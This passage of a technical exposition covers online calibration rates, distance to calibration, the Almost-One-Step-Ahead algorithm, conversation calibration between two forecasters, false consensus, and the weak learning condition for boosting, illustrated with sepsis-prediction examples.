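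This argument also gives a rate. With grid steps of 1/m, the critic needs one test for each way of labelling the m + 1 grid values "too high" or "too low", or 2^(m+1) tests in all. The no-regret algorithm falls short of the best test by about √(m/T) per day, and the grid adds an error of up to 1/m per day. These two errors are equal when m is about T^(1/3), which gives a total error over T days of order T^(2/3).

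### The best known rates for expected calibration error

Foster and Vohra's T^(2/3) bound stood for more than two decades. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan and colleagues, 2024) first improved it, lowering the exponent by an unspecified amount. Its proof did not provide an efficient algorithm, but *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) did. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the best explicit bound, T^0.662942288. If we ignore constants, this lowers the bound on total error over a million days from 10,000 to about 9,500.

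Dagan and colleagues also proved that no forecaster can guarantee a calibration error below order T^0.54389, which is about 1,800 over a million days. The best possible exponent is therefore between 0.544 and 0.663.

Chance alone produces errors on the order of √T when Bob makes the same forecast every day, and larger errors when he has to use many different forecasts. If half of all patients develop sepsis and Bob says 0.5 on 10,000 days, the number of cases will typically differ from 5,000 by about 50. If he instead uses 25 different forecasts near 0.5, each on 400 days, the typical error is about 10 per forecast, or 250 in total.

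Bob can try to repair such errors later. If too many patients fell ill on the days when he said 0.5, he can say 0.5 again on days when the risk is lower, until the average is right. *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020) shows how an opponent can prevent this. After Bob has been too low at 0.5, the opponent chooses only risks above 0.5, so saying 0.5 again would make the error worse. Bob has to use new forecasts, which collect chance errors too. The opponent stops once the total error is large enough. This strategy forces an error of order T^0.528, so Bob can't guarantee an error of order √T.

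Qiao and Valiant analyzed the contest as a board game called sign preservation. The opponent picks an empty cell in a row, and the forecaster writes a plus or a minus in it. A plus means that the forecast for that cell has been too low, and a minus that it has been too high. Before writing, the forecaster may erase any minus to the left of the chosen cell and any plus to its right, because a day whose risk matches the chosen cell can repair those errors. The more signs the opponent can keep on the board, the larger the calibration error. Dagan and colleagues showed that if the opponent may reuse erased cells, a good strategy for the forecaster also yields a forecasting algorithm. Dai and Fishelson got their exponent by finding a better strategy.

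### Distance to calibration

The agreement proof doesn't need a small expected calibration error. It only needs Bob's predictions to be close to calibrated ones, because a small change in the predictions causes only a small change in squared error. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, proposed this closeness as a measure. For predictions p₁, …, p_T it is

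CalDist = the smallest possible value of Σ |p_t − q_t|,

where q₁, …, q_T can be any sequence that is perfectly calibrated for the same outcomes.

The earlier base-rate forecaster said 0.4001, 0.4002 and so on. Every q_t can be 0.4 in that case, so the distance is at most 0.021, although the expected calibration error is about 9.6. The distance never exceeds the expected calibration error, because Bob could replace each forecast with the average outcome on the days he made it.

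Dawid's opponent can do much less harm under this measure. If Bob switches between 0.499 and 0.501, the opponent can make every forecast miss by about half, but the average outcome can still be close to 0.5. A deterministic forecaster can therefore succeed. Qiao and Zheng (2024) proved in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* that an expected distance of order √T is possible. Their forecaster was the solution of a game whose size grows doubly exponentially in T, so nobody could run it in practice. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) found a deterministic algorithm a few lines long, which they presented in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration*.

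### The Almost-One-Step-Ahead algorithm

Bob restricts his forecasts to the grid 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. He also keeps the record of an imaginary forecaster who may choose between two neighbouring grid values after seeing the outcome. Each day has four steps.

1. For each grid value p, Bob computes the imaginary forecaster's bias, the sum of p − y over all earlier days on which that forecaster chose p. A positive bias means that p has been too high.
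2. He looks for two neighbouring values, the lower with a bias of zero or less and the upper with a bias of zero or more. Such a pair always exists, because a forecast of 0 can never be too high and a forecast of 1 can never be too low.
3. He announces either of the two values. It doesn't matter which.
4. When the outcome arrives, the imaginary forecaster chooses the value closer to it, the upper one if the patient developed sepsis and the lower one if not. Bob adds this choice to the record.

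The table shows six days on a grid with steps of 0.2. Bob always takes the lowest qualifying pair and announces its lower value. He faces Dawid's opponent, who picks sepsis (1) exactly when the forecast is below 0.5.

| Day | Pair | Bob says | Outcome | Imaginary forecast | Its bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
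| 3 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

On day 1 all biases are zero, so every pair qualifies. On day 2 the value 0.2 has a negative bias and can no longer be the upper member of a pair, so Bob moves up. By day 4 he has reached 0.6, and the opponent switches to healthy patients. After six days Bob's expected calibration error is 4.2, as large as the opponent could want. His distance to calibration is only 1.8, because four of the six patients fell ill and raising every forecast to 2/3 would make him calibrated.

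The imaginary forecaster's bias at any grid value stays between −1 and 1. The lower value of a pair has a bias of zero or less, and the forecaster chooses it only when the outcome is 0, which raises the bias by at most 1. The upper value has a bias of zero or more, and the forecaster chooses it only when the outcome is 1, which lowers the bias by at most 1. With m + 1 grid values, the forecaster's expected calibration error is therefore at most m + 1, however long the game lasts.

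Bob has to forecast before the outcome is known, so he cannot copy the imaginary forecaster, but his forecast is always within 1/m of the imaginary one. Over T days, the two sequences therefore differ by at most T/m in total, and Bob's distance to calibration is at most T/m + m + 1. Setting m = √T makes this bound 2√T + 1. Over 10,000 days, with grid steps of 0.01, his distance is at most 201, or about 0.02 per day. Dawid's opponent would still push his expected calibration error to at least 5,000.

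A related idea appeared earlier in *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022), where the forecaster may announce two neighbouring values instead of one. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues assume that outcomes are 0 or 1. If the outcome can be a proportion, it may fall between the two values of the pair and push a bias in the wrong direction, but only by half a grid step, so the bound still grows like √T.

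No algorithm can improve on √T by more than a constant factor, though this was not proved until November 2026. Fair coin tosses are not enough to prove it, because Qiao and Zheng found a forecaster whose expected distance against them is only of order (log T)^(3/2). When there have been too many heads, this kind of forecaster predicts slightly more than 0.5 for a while, which offsets the surplus and adds little to the distance.

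Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, constructed an opponent who makes such corrections cause calibration errors of their own. When sepsis has been more common than the forecasts implied, the opponent raises the chance of sepsis above one half, and Bob has to forecast even higher than that to remove the surplus. When sepsis has been rarer than forecast, he has to forecast below the true chance to remove the deficit. His high forecasts end up too high and his low ones too low. If he doesn't correct, the surplus or deficit is likely to reach √T/3, and the opponent then repeats one outcome until the end to keep it from shrinking. Either way, Bob's expected distance to calibration is at least about 0.03√T.

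### From one forecaster to a conversation

An agent in a conversation must be calibrated at every round, given what the partner has just said. Collina and colleagues' procedure, Converse, turns any existing predictive model into such an agent. It is written for the agent who speaks first, so suppose for now that Bob speaks in the odd rounds and Alice in the even ones.

In round 1 Bob announces his existing model's prediction from the laboratory data. For each later round in which he speaks, he runs a separate copy of Almost-One-Step-Ahead for each bucket that Alice's last prediction could fall into. Suppose the buckets are 0.1 wide and Alice says 0.62 in round 2. If this is not yet ε-agreement, Bob announces the forecast from the copy for round 3 and the bucket from 0.6 to 0.7. If she says 0.55 in round 4, he uses the copy for round 5 and the bucket from 0.5 to 0.6. Once the outcome is known,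 he updates only the copies he used that day.

Each copy handles one round and bucket, on exactly the days over which conversation calibration measures Bob's error for that round and bucket. Alice influences which copy Bob uses each day, but a copy processes only a sequence of outcomes, and its bound holds for every sequence. Bob therefore stays conversation calibrated even if Alice talks nonsense or works with the opponent who picks the outcomes.

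The choice of grid for a copy depends on how many days the copy will handle, which Bob doesn't know in advance. So he restarts the copy after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on days, each time with a finer grid. This makes the bound a few times larger, but it still grows like √n for a copy that handles n days.

A weakness of Converse is that, from round 3 on, Bob's forecasts depend only on Alice's last bucket and past outcomes. Today's laboratory data can affect the final prediction only through his opening forecast and Alice's reaction to it. If Alice says 0.7 whatever she hears, as in the earlier example, Bob will end up near 0.7 too. An engineer could also give Bob separate copies of his forecasting algorithm for different values of his opening forecast. That would preserve more of his information, but each copy would learn from fewer days.

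### How many days the guarantee needs

The agreement theorem subtracts an error term β(T) from the progress in each round. To keep β(T) small, Bob needs narrow buckets and many days in each of them. With buckets of width g, an average bucket gets gT days, and a total error of √(gT) is 1/√(gT) per day. This equals the bucket width when g = T^(−1/3). Collina and colleagues then get β(T) = 12T^(−1/3). For agreement within 2/(ε²δ) rounds, β(T) may be at most ε²δ/2, which requires

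T ≥ (24/(ε²δ))³.

The number of days grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³), so halving ε multiplies it by 64. With ε = δ = 0.1, the number is 24,000³, or about 1.4 × 10¹³. Each "day" is one case, so even a hospital network with a million cases per calendar day would need about 38,000 years. The buckets would be 1/24,000 wide, and in a round that every conversation reached, an average bucket would contain 576 million cases.

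Even this figure assumes an error of √n over n days, which is too low for the algorithm as it stands. With an error of 2√n + 1, the number of days rises to about 4.7 × 10¹³, and the restarts add more. The figure would be far higher if the proof required a small expected calibration error. In the general formula, the exponent is (2 − a)/(1 − a) for an error that grows like n^a. The exponent is 3 for √n and 4 for n^(2/3), and 24,000⁴ is about 3.3 × 10¹⁷.

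The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for ε = δ = 0.1 within the lifetime of any hospital. But 1.4 × 10¹³ days is only an upper bound. That many days are enough in the worst case, and nobody has proved that agents need anywhere near that many. The calculation assumes that the cases are spread over the buckets in the least favourable way and that every copy makes its largest possible error. Real patients' outcomes aren't chosen to make the forecasts wrong, and Qiao and Zheng's result for fair coins shows how much smaller the error can be without such an adversary. The bound also falls sharply for looser targets, to 27 billion days for ε = δ = 0.2 and about 7 million for ε = δ = 0.5.

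Ji and Gu's lower bound limits how far better algorithms could reduce the figure. Since √n is the best possible rate for each copy, a much smaller worst-case guarantee would require a proof that uses the buckets more efficiently, or assumptions about the data. In practice, Alice and Bob could also measure their calibration so far instead of relying on the worst case.

### Full calibration in many dimensions

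The results so far concern a single number per patient. Suppose instead that Bob has to assign probabilities to d possible diagnoses. He is fully calibrated if, on the days when he announces any particular list of d probabilities, each diagnosis occurs at its listed rate. If the probabilities are multiples of 0.1, there are 92,378 possible lists for 10 diagnoses and about 20 million for 20. Older algorithms treat each list separately, so they need on the order of (1/ε)^(cd) days, for some constant c, to reduce the average error to ε.

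*High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) gives the first algorithm that needs a number of days polynomial in d when ε is fixed. Each day, the algorithm picks one of several simple forecasters at random. Each forecaster announces how often every diagnosis has occurred in a recent window, and the windows have very different lengths. If the frequencies in a long window predict the next stretch badly, then the diagnoses in short stretches must have lower entropy, meaning they are less varied, than those in the window as a whole. Entropy starts at no more than log d and cannot fall below zero, so only a limited number of window lengths can give bad forecasts. The agreement proof uses squared error in the same way.

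Peng's algorithm needs about d^(1/ε²) days, up to constants and logarithms in the exponent. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to other kinds of forecast, but its bound was still exponential in d for predicting d separate yes-or-no events, such as complications that can occur together. *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) reduced the number of days to d^(O(1/ε)) for both this problem and Peng's. Its algorithm stores weighted averages of past outcomes, with weights proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on from the most recent day backwards. It then draws its forecast at random from these averages, using the same weights.

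For 100 diagnoses and ε = 0.1, if we again ignore constants, the number of days falls from 10²⁰⁰ to 10²⁰, which is still far too many for a hospital. Peng proved that every algorithm needs at least about d^(log(1/ε)) days, so further progress is limited. If the required accuracy is 1/d, this lower bound grows faster than any polynomial in d.

Fewer days can be enough when the true probabilities vary in only a few ways. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026) studies multicalibration, a stronger condition that requires calibration within many groups of cases at once. If a single severity score determines the probabilities of all the diagnoses, those probabilities vary along one dimension, however many diagnoses there are. With s such dimensions, the number of days needed is roughly d/ε^(s+2), so the exponent depends on s instead of d.

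In their agreement theorem for d numbers, Collina and colleagues require Bob to be conversation calibrated for each number separately, given only Alice's last prediction of that number, rather than fully calibrated. This multiplies the number of copies of Almost-One-Step-Ahead by d, and the bound on the number of rounds grows from 1/(ε²δ) to d/(ε²δ) in the limit of perfect calibration. Bob may still be wrong about particular combinations. For example, he may overestimate kidney failure whenever he also predicts a high risk of sepsis, as long as he underestimates it equally often on other days with the same kidney forecast.

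## Why agreement need not mean an accurate prediction

Conversation calibration leads to fast agreement, but it only requires predictions to match the average outcomes on groups of days. Two agents can meet this requirement while ignoring most of what they know, and then agree on a prediction far worse than one based on both agents' information.

### Two signs that matter only together

Suppose a patient develops sepsis exactly when one of two signs is present and the other is absent. Each sign is present in half of all patients, independently of the other. Alice can observe only the first sign, and Bob only the second.

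The risk is 1/2 whatever Alice observes, so she says 0.5. She would say this about any patient, so Bob learns nothing from it and also says 0.5. The conversation ends in round 2 with an average squared error of 0.25, although the two signs together determine the outcome. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this a false consensus.

Alice and Bob have reasoned correctly as Bayesians. They share a correct prior and their posteriors are common knowledge, so they would both keep predicting 0.5 in further rounds. They are also conversation calibrated, because half of the patients develop sepsis on the days when both predict 0.5.

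For exact Bayesians, the example depends on a perfect balance. If the second sign were present in 51% of patients, Alice would say 0.51 when the first sign is absent and 0.49 when it is present. Bob could then work out what she saw and give the right answer in round 2, but only if he treats 0.49 and 0.51 differently. If he puts them in the same bucket, or if Alice uses Aaronson's short messages and says "medium" in both cases, they settle near 0.5 as before.

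### An agent who only repeats

In the two-sign example, neither agent could have done better alone, but agents can also agree while ignoring information that one of them could have used alone. Bob stays conversation calibrated if he repeats the predictions of a calibrated Alice, because the definition doesn't require him to use his own features. On the earlier 100 patients for whom Alice opens with 0.7, they would agree in round 2 with a total squared error of 21, although Bob could have reached 15 by using his laboratory data.

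### What agreement does secure

With conversation calibration, the final predictions still do at least as well as Alice's opening predictions and Bob's first replies. The theorem of Collina and colleagues ensures this because calibrated replies don't raise the total squared error, apart from small terms for imperfect calibration.

For Bob, however, the guarantee compares the final prediction with his first reply after hearing Alice, not with the forecast he could have made from the laboratory data. When he repeats Alice, his first reply and the final prediction are the same, so the guarantee holds even though he never used his better forecast.

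Bob can close this gap with one more test. Collina and colleagues point out in their tutorial that a forecaster needs only one extra condition to do at least as well as any given model. Let M be the model's forecast from the laboratory data, p Bob's reply and y the outcome. The condition is

Σ (M − p)(p − y) = 0.

If Bob passes the test, his model's total squared error exceeds his own by Σ (M − p)², so he does at least as well as his model. When he repeats Alice's predictions on the 100 days, the test's sum is −6 and he fails. In the two-sign example, the test changes nothing because his model also predicts 0.5.

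### Merging two predictions by a fixed rule

Alice and Bob could also skip the conversation and put their separate predictions into a formula, such as the average. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) studies such formulas for yes-or-no decisions and measures accuracy as the share of correct decisions. (Kenny Peng is not the Peng of the high-dimensional calibration algorithm.) Both agents are calibrated, and alone, each would predict sepsis when their own probability is above 0.5. A collaboration strategy is any deterministic rule that turns the two probabilities into one decision.

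Peng and colleagues call a strategy reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate agent, whatever the population of patients. That is a low standard. They proved that any strategy that meets it must follow the same agent every time, unless another agent is certain and says exactly 0 or 1. (When the favoured agent says exactly 0.5, the rule must always make the same choice.)

The method of their proof yields these 18 patients, on whom averaging fails:

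| Patients | Sepsis | Alice says | Bob says | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.54 |
| 6 | yes | 0.75 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | yes | 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | no | 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 6 | yes | 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 1 | yes | 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 |

Alice is calibrated. She gives a sepsis probability of 0.75 to eight patients, six of whom develop it, 1/3 to three patients, one of whom does, and 1 to the remaining seven, who all do. Bob's record is the same with the two agents' roles reversed. Deciding alone, each agent misjudges three patients. The average of their probabilities is above 0.5 for every patient, so the averaging rule always predicts sepsis and misjudges four. Following the more confident agent produces the same four errors.

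A rule that predicts no sepsis whenever one agent says 0.75 and the other says 1/3 would be correct for all 18 patients. But in other populations, every patient with those two predictions develops sepsis. In the proof, we construct such a population for any rule and any pair of predictions strictly between 0 and 1. The pair occurs only with the outcome opposite to the rule's decision, and we add other patients to keep both agents calibrated. If the rule sometimes overrules Alice and sometimes overrules Bob, we can mix two such populations so that the rule is less accurate than either agent.

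Certainty is an exception because other information cannot undermine it. If Alice is calibrated, every patient for whom she predicts 1 develops sepsis, whatever Bob says. Of the patients for whom she predicts 0.95, 95% develop sepsis, but it may be that none of those for whom Bob says 0.3 do. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one agent could make the decisions while the other overrules only obvious mistakes.

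The theorem does not hold for squared error. Peng and colleagues note that averaging is reliable under squared error, because the squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors. Averaging can still be worse than using the better agent alone. For example, averaging the predictions of the earlier discerning and base-rate forecasters gives a total squared error of 3.45, compared with 3.0 for the discerning forecaster alone.

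The theorem also assumes that the rule is fixed without knowing how the two agents' predictions occur together. With a long enough record, Bob could learn that patients like the 18 above never develop sepsis when Alice says 0.75 and his own data suggest 1/3. Conversation calibration requires some of this learning, because his replies must be unbiased given what Alice has just said.

### When no function of the two predictions is enough

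Even unlimited data about the two predictions may not help, because the predictions can leave out the information that matters. Collina and colleagues prove this in *Collaborative Prediction* with a case where all the best predictors are linear, meaning each is a weighted sum of features plus a constant.

In a medical version, Alice knows a patient's normal level of some protein, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Sepsis, which strikes half of the patients regardless of their normal level, adds one unit. Bob measures the current level. The four possible cases are equally likely:

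| Normal level (Alice sees) | Current level (Bob sees) | Outcome | Alice's best prediction | Bob's best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Alice's best predictor is the constant 0.5, and Bob's is half the current level. The best predictor that uses both features is the current level minus the normal level, and it is always right.

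When the current level is 1, both agents say 0.5 whether or not the patient develops sepsis. Any function of their two predictions must give all these patients the same number. The best choice is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. These patients make up half of the total, so the average error is at least 0.125, which is what Bob achieves without Alice. The joint predictor has an error of 0. (The original example uses outcomes of −1 and 1, which makes every squared error four times as large. Bob's error is then 1/2, although the printed proof gives 1/4.)

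By talking, the agents can recover information that their separate predictions leave out. Once Bob says 0.5, Alice can infer that the current level is 1, subtract the normal level and announce the exact answer. But if she speaks first and they stop at the first ε-agreement, half of the conversations end in round 2 with both agents at 0.5, before she can give the exact answer in round 3. In *Collaborative Prediction*, the agents talk for a fixed number of rounds each day, so they don't stop early.

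### Information substitutes

For Bayesians with a common prior, some theorems do guarantee that agreement is accurate if the prior has a suitable structure. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, require the agents' information to have diminishing returns. This means that learning what Alice knows must help someone without Bob's information at least as much as it helps someone who already has it.

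Let σ stand for what Alice sees and τ for what Bob sees. Suppose an observer knows only that σ lies in some set S and τ in some set T, perhaps from listening to the conversation. Write err( ) for the expected squared error, over the cases in S and T, of the best prediction from the information in brackets. The information substitutes condition is

err(S, τ) − err(σ, τ) ≤ err(S, T) − err(σ, T), for every S and every T.

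The left side is the gain from learning σ when τ is already known, and the right side is the gain when only T is known. If Alice and Bob read the same laboratory report, the left side is always zero and the condition holds. In the two-sign example, with S and T containing all the possibilities, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0, so the condition fails.

The condition has to hold for every S and T because a conversation can stop at any of them. Frongillo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that both agents see. Each agent also sees one private bit, and the outcome is 1 if the bits differ. After heads the bits match 90% of the time, and after tails they differ 90% of the time. Across all cases the inequality holds, with 0.09 on the left and 0.16 on the right, because the coin accounts for most of the predictive value. But after heads both agents predict 0.1 and agree immediately,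 although their two bits together would determine the outcome. In those cases the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0, so the inequality fails.

If the substitutes condition holds and the agents' final predictions have a mean squared difference of at most 4η, then each prediction has a mean squared difference of at most 10η^(1/3) from the pooled posterior, the prediction they would make after sharing everything. Frongillo and colleagues prove this by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals. Because the agents nearly agree, their predictions usually fall in the same interval, so Bob would gain little from hearing which interval Alice's prediction is in. Once that interval is known, the rest of Alice's information can change her prediction only slightly. Under the substitutes condition, that information cannot improve Bob's prediction more than it improves hers, so his prediction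 must already be close to the pooled posterior.

The bound is loose. To guarantee that the predictions are typically within 0.1 of the pooled posterior, it requires them to be typically within about 0.00006 of each other. But it applies however the agents reached agreement, and it implies that their predictions will stay fairly close to each other if they keep talking. Without the condition, Bayesians may nearly agree for many rounds and then disagree sharply.

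Kong and Schoenebeck instead assume that Alice's and Bob's information is independent once the outcome is known. They measure information by how much it reduces uncertainty about the outcome on average, in bits. If neither agent has more than ε bits left to contribute, pooling everything would add at most 2ε bits, or nε for n agents. This bound holds because, under their assumption, the agents' remaining information never adds more together than the sum of what each agent's would add alone, and conversation preserves the independence. In the two-sign example, by contrast, each agent's information provides 0 bits alone, but the two together provide 1 bit.

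### How restrictive the conditions are

Kong and Schoenebeck's condition is unlikely to hold for sepsis. Among patients who develop sepsis, the most severe cases probably look worse to Alice and have worse laboratory values, so the two kinds of information are related even when the outcome is known.

Frongillo and colleagues' condition allows such overlap, but it can fail in ordinary cases where the other condition holds. Suppose 1 patient in 100 has a disease, and Alice and Bob each run an independent test that is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy patients. One positive result raises the probability of disease from 1% to about 8%, and a second raises it to 45%. The first test lowers the expected squared error by about 0.0007 and the second by about 0.0029, so the returns are increasing. The same two tests have diminishing returns if we measure error in bits. Whether two pieces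 of information count as substitutes therefore depends partly on how we measure error.

Both conditions also exclude the cases in which a long conversation is most useful. Under Kong and Schoenebeck's condition, one round of announcements gives everyone who speaks or listens the pooled posterior, because each agent's evidence multiplies the odds. In the example with two tests, a positive result multiplies the odds by 9, whatever the other test showed. Frongillo and colleagues similarly prove that, under their condition, if Alice and Bob exchange only their opening predictions, rounded to the nearest multiple of h, both end up within a mean squared distance of h² from the pooled posterior.

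In the earlier conversation about 100 patients, Alice's bedside observation reduced her squared error only after she had heard from Bob. This violates the substitutes condition, as does the protein example, but in both cases the agents improved their predictions by talking for another round.

Alice and Bob would also struggle to check either condition, because each is a property of the common prior, which a doctor and a model are unlikely to have. Frongillo and colleagues show that violating their condition by a small amount δ adds only δ to the error bound, but estimating δ also requires knowing the prior.

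The two-sign example rules out any guarantee that agents will reach the pooled posterior under every prior. Collina and colleagues therefore use a weaker benchmark, the best predictor in a chosen joint class, and replace the assumption about the prior with the weak learning condition on classes of predictors. If the joint class contains only linear predictors, the best one for the two-sign example is the constant 0.5, which Alice and Bob already predict.

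## The weak learning condition for matching a predictor that sees everything

Suppose a statistician had Alice's bedside notes and Bob's laboratory data for every patient, and after T days picked the single best predictor from some class, such as the linear ones. Alice and Bob never pool their features, but in *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina and colleagues give conditions under which their predictions are about as accurate as the statistician's choice. The central theorem concerns a single sequence of predictions, one per day, and it doesn't matter who made them. If nobody could improve the sequence in a certain way using Alice's features alone, or Bob's features alone, then no predictor in the joint class would have done better. (How a conversation produces such a sequence is a separate problem.)

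### External regret and swap regret

Alice's class, H_A, contains predictors that use only her features. Bob's class, H_B, contains predictors that use only his, and the joint class, H_J, contains predictors that can use both. All three classes include the constant predictors, which give every patient the same number.

External regret compares the predictions p with the best single predictor in a class H, chosen in hindsight:

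External regret to H = Σ (p − y)² − min Σ (h(x) − y)².

Here x stands for the features that h uses, both sums run over all T days, and the minimum is over the predictors h in H. If the result is zero or less, the predictions have no external regret.

Swap regret allows a different best predictor for each value v that appears among the predictions:

Swap regret to H = Σ (p − y)² − Σᵥ [ min Σ (h(x) − y)² ], where the innermost sum runs over the days with p = v.

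*Fast Rates for Swap-Agnostic Learning of Proper Losses* (2026) represents this benchmark as a function φ that assigns a predictor to each predicted value. Since φ can assign the same predictor to every value, swap regret is at least as large as external regret.

It can be much larger. Suppose a patient develops sepsis only when two signs are both present. Alice sees the first sign and Bob sees the second, and each combination occurs in 25 of 100 patients. Take the predictions that Alice's best linear predictor would make, 0.5 if the first sign is present and 0 if not, and compare them with Bob's class of linear predictors:

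| First sign | Second sign | Sepsis | Prediction | Squared error of the predictions | Squared error of Bob's best single predictor | Squared error of Bob's best predictor for each value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| absent | present | no | 0 | 0 | 6.25 | 0 |
| present | absent | no | 0.5 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 |
| present | present | yes | 0.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 0 |
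| Total | | | | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

Bob's best single predictor is 0.5 when the second sign is present and 0 otherwise. It is no better than the predictions in the table, so their external regret to his class is 0. But if he can treat the 50 patients with a prediction of 0.5 separately, he can predict 1 when the second sign is present and 0 when it is absent, and he is always right, so the swap regret to his class is 12.5.

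The predictions have no regret of either kind to Alice's class, because the first sign is the same for all patients who receive the same prediction. So they have no external regret to either agent's own class. Yet a linear predictor that uses both signs does better. If we code each sign as 1 when present and 0 when absent, half their sum minus 1/4 is off by exactly 1/4 for every patient, for a total squared error of 6.25. Collina and colleagues use this example to prove that external regret to the agents' own classes is too weak a test.

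A forecaster with no swap regret to a class that includes the constants is also perfectly calibrated. If the class contains only constants, the best one for the days when the forecaster predicts v is the average outcome on those days, so swap regret equals the excess squared error due to miscalibration, which was 0.5 for the alarmist in the earlier table. A calibrated forecaster can still have swap regret to a class that can use features. The earlier base-rate forecaster is calibrated but has a swap regret of at least 1.8 to any class that includes the discerning forecaster.

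### Boosting and weak learners

Boosting methods in machine learning combine many slightly useful predictors into a strong one. A weak learner only has to find a predictor a little better than a trivial guess, while a strong learner has to get close to the best possible error. Schapire introduced boosting in 1990 for yes-or-no classification. The two-agent theory builds on a single-agent version for squared error, which Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues developed in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (2023).

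The algorithm can start from any predictions. It groups the cases that received the same prediction, fits a new predictor to each group by ordinary regression, rounds the results to a grid, then regroups the cases and repeats. It stops when another round barely reduces the error.

On the 100 patients above, we could start by predicting 0.25 for everyone, which gives a total squared error of 18.75. A regression on the first sign changes the predictions to 0 and 0.5 and lowers the error to 12.5. A regression on the second sign, for only the 50 patients at 0.5, then lowers the error to 0. Together, these one-sign regressions produce a rule that no linear predictor can match, even one that uses both signs.

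Boosting can also get stuck if no predictor in the class improves any group, even though better predictions are possible. The weak learning condition of Globus-Harris and colleagues rules this out. Whenever the best possible predictor beats the best constant by more than γ on a subset of cases defined by their features, the class must contain a predictor that also beats the constant by more than γ there. The condition is called weak because the best possible predictor may do far better than that. If the condition holds, the algorithm stops after at most 2/γ² repetitions, with an average error within 2γ of the lowest possible. Earlier theories of boosting for squared error typically assumed that the error could be driven to almost zero, whereas this one allows for outcomes that nobody can predict exactly.

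They also studied a version in which a chosen class replaces the best possible predictor. Collina and colleagues extend that version to two agents. H_A and H_B satisfy the weak learning condition with respect to H_J, with margin function w, if the following holds for every probability distribution over features and outcomes and every γ from 0 to 1:

If the best predictor in H_J beats the best constant by at least γ, then some predictor in H_A or H_B beats the best constant by at least w(γ).

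Each gain is a reduction in expected squared error. The function w must be continuous, strictly increasing and convex, with w(γ) at most γ. The useful predictor may belong to Alice's class for some patient populations and to Bob's for others.

The condition must hold for every distribution, so it is a property of the three classes and not of the patients. We can prove that it holds before the first patient arrives, without a prior. We can also apply it to any group of past days by treating each day in the group as equally likely.

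### Proof of the boosting theorem

The theorem is that a sequence of predictions with no swap regret to either H_A or H_B has no external regret to H_J if the weak learning condition holds. Suppose, to the contrary, that some joint predictor h had a lower total squared error than the predictions.

1. Group the days by predicted value. The total error is a sum over these groups, so h must have a lower error than the predictions on at least one of them, say the group with value v.
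2. Both own classes include the constants, so the predictions are calibrated and v is the average outcome in its group. No other constant has a lower squared error there.
3. On this group, h therefore beats the best constant. By the weak learning condition, some predictor in Alice's or Bob's own class beats it too.
4. Using that predictor in place of v, on these days only, would lower the error. The sequence would then have positive swap regret to that agent's class, which contradicts the assumption.

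In the example with 100 patients, the joint linear predictor lowers the error from 12.5 to 3.125 on the 50 patients with a prediction of 0.5 and raises it from 0 to 3.125 on the other 50. Its whole advantage comes from the group at 0.5, where Bob's second sign is also useful by itself.

The proof groups days by predicted value because the weak learning condition only compares predictors with constants. The predictions vary across all 100 patients but are constant within each group. External regret would fail at step 4, because the rule that makes Bob right about every patient with a prediction of 0.5 would make him wrong about 25 of the other patients if he had to use it for everyone.

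Real predictions will have a little swap regret. Let r be their average swap regret per day when the benchmark may choose from either own class for each value. (This is at most the sum of the regrets to the two classes.) In the group with value v, let γᵥ be the amount per day by which the best joint predictor for that group beats the best constant. One of the own classes then beats that constant by at least w(γᵥ), so the average of w(γᵥ) over all days is at most r. Because w is convex, w of the average γᵥ is no larger than the average of w(γᵥ). The average γᵥ is therefore at most w⁻¹(r), where w⁻¹ is the inverse of w. Miscalibration can add at most r, which is no more than w⁻¹(r), and so

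average squared error of the predictions − average squared error of the best joint predictor ≤ 2w⁻¹(r).

Swap regret has the same weakness as expected calibration error. If no prediction repeats exactly, a separate constant can fit each day's outcome perfectly, so the swap regret equals the total squared error. Collina and colleagues therefore also use a distance to swap regret, modelled on distance to calibration. If changing the predictions by a total of q would reduce the average swap regret to r, the bound above grows by at most 3q/T.

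### Why linear predictors satisfy the condition

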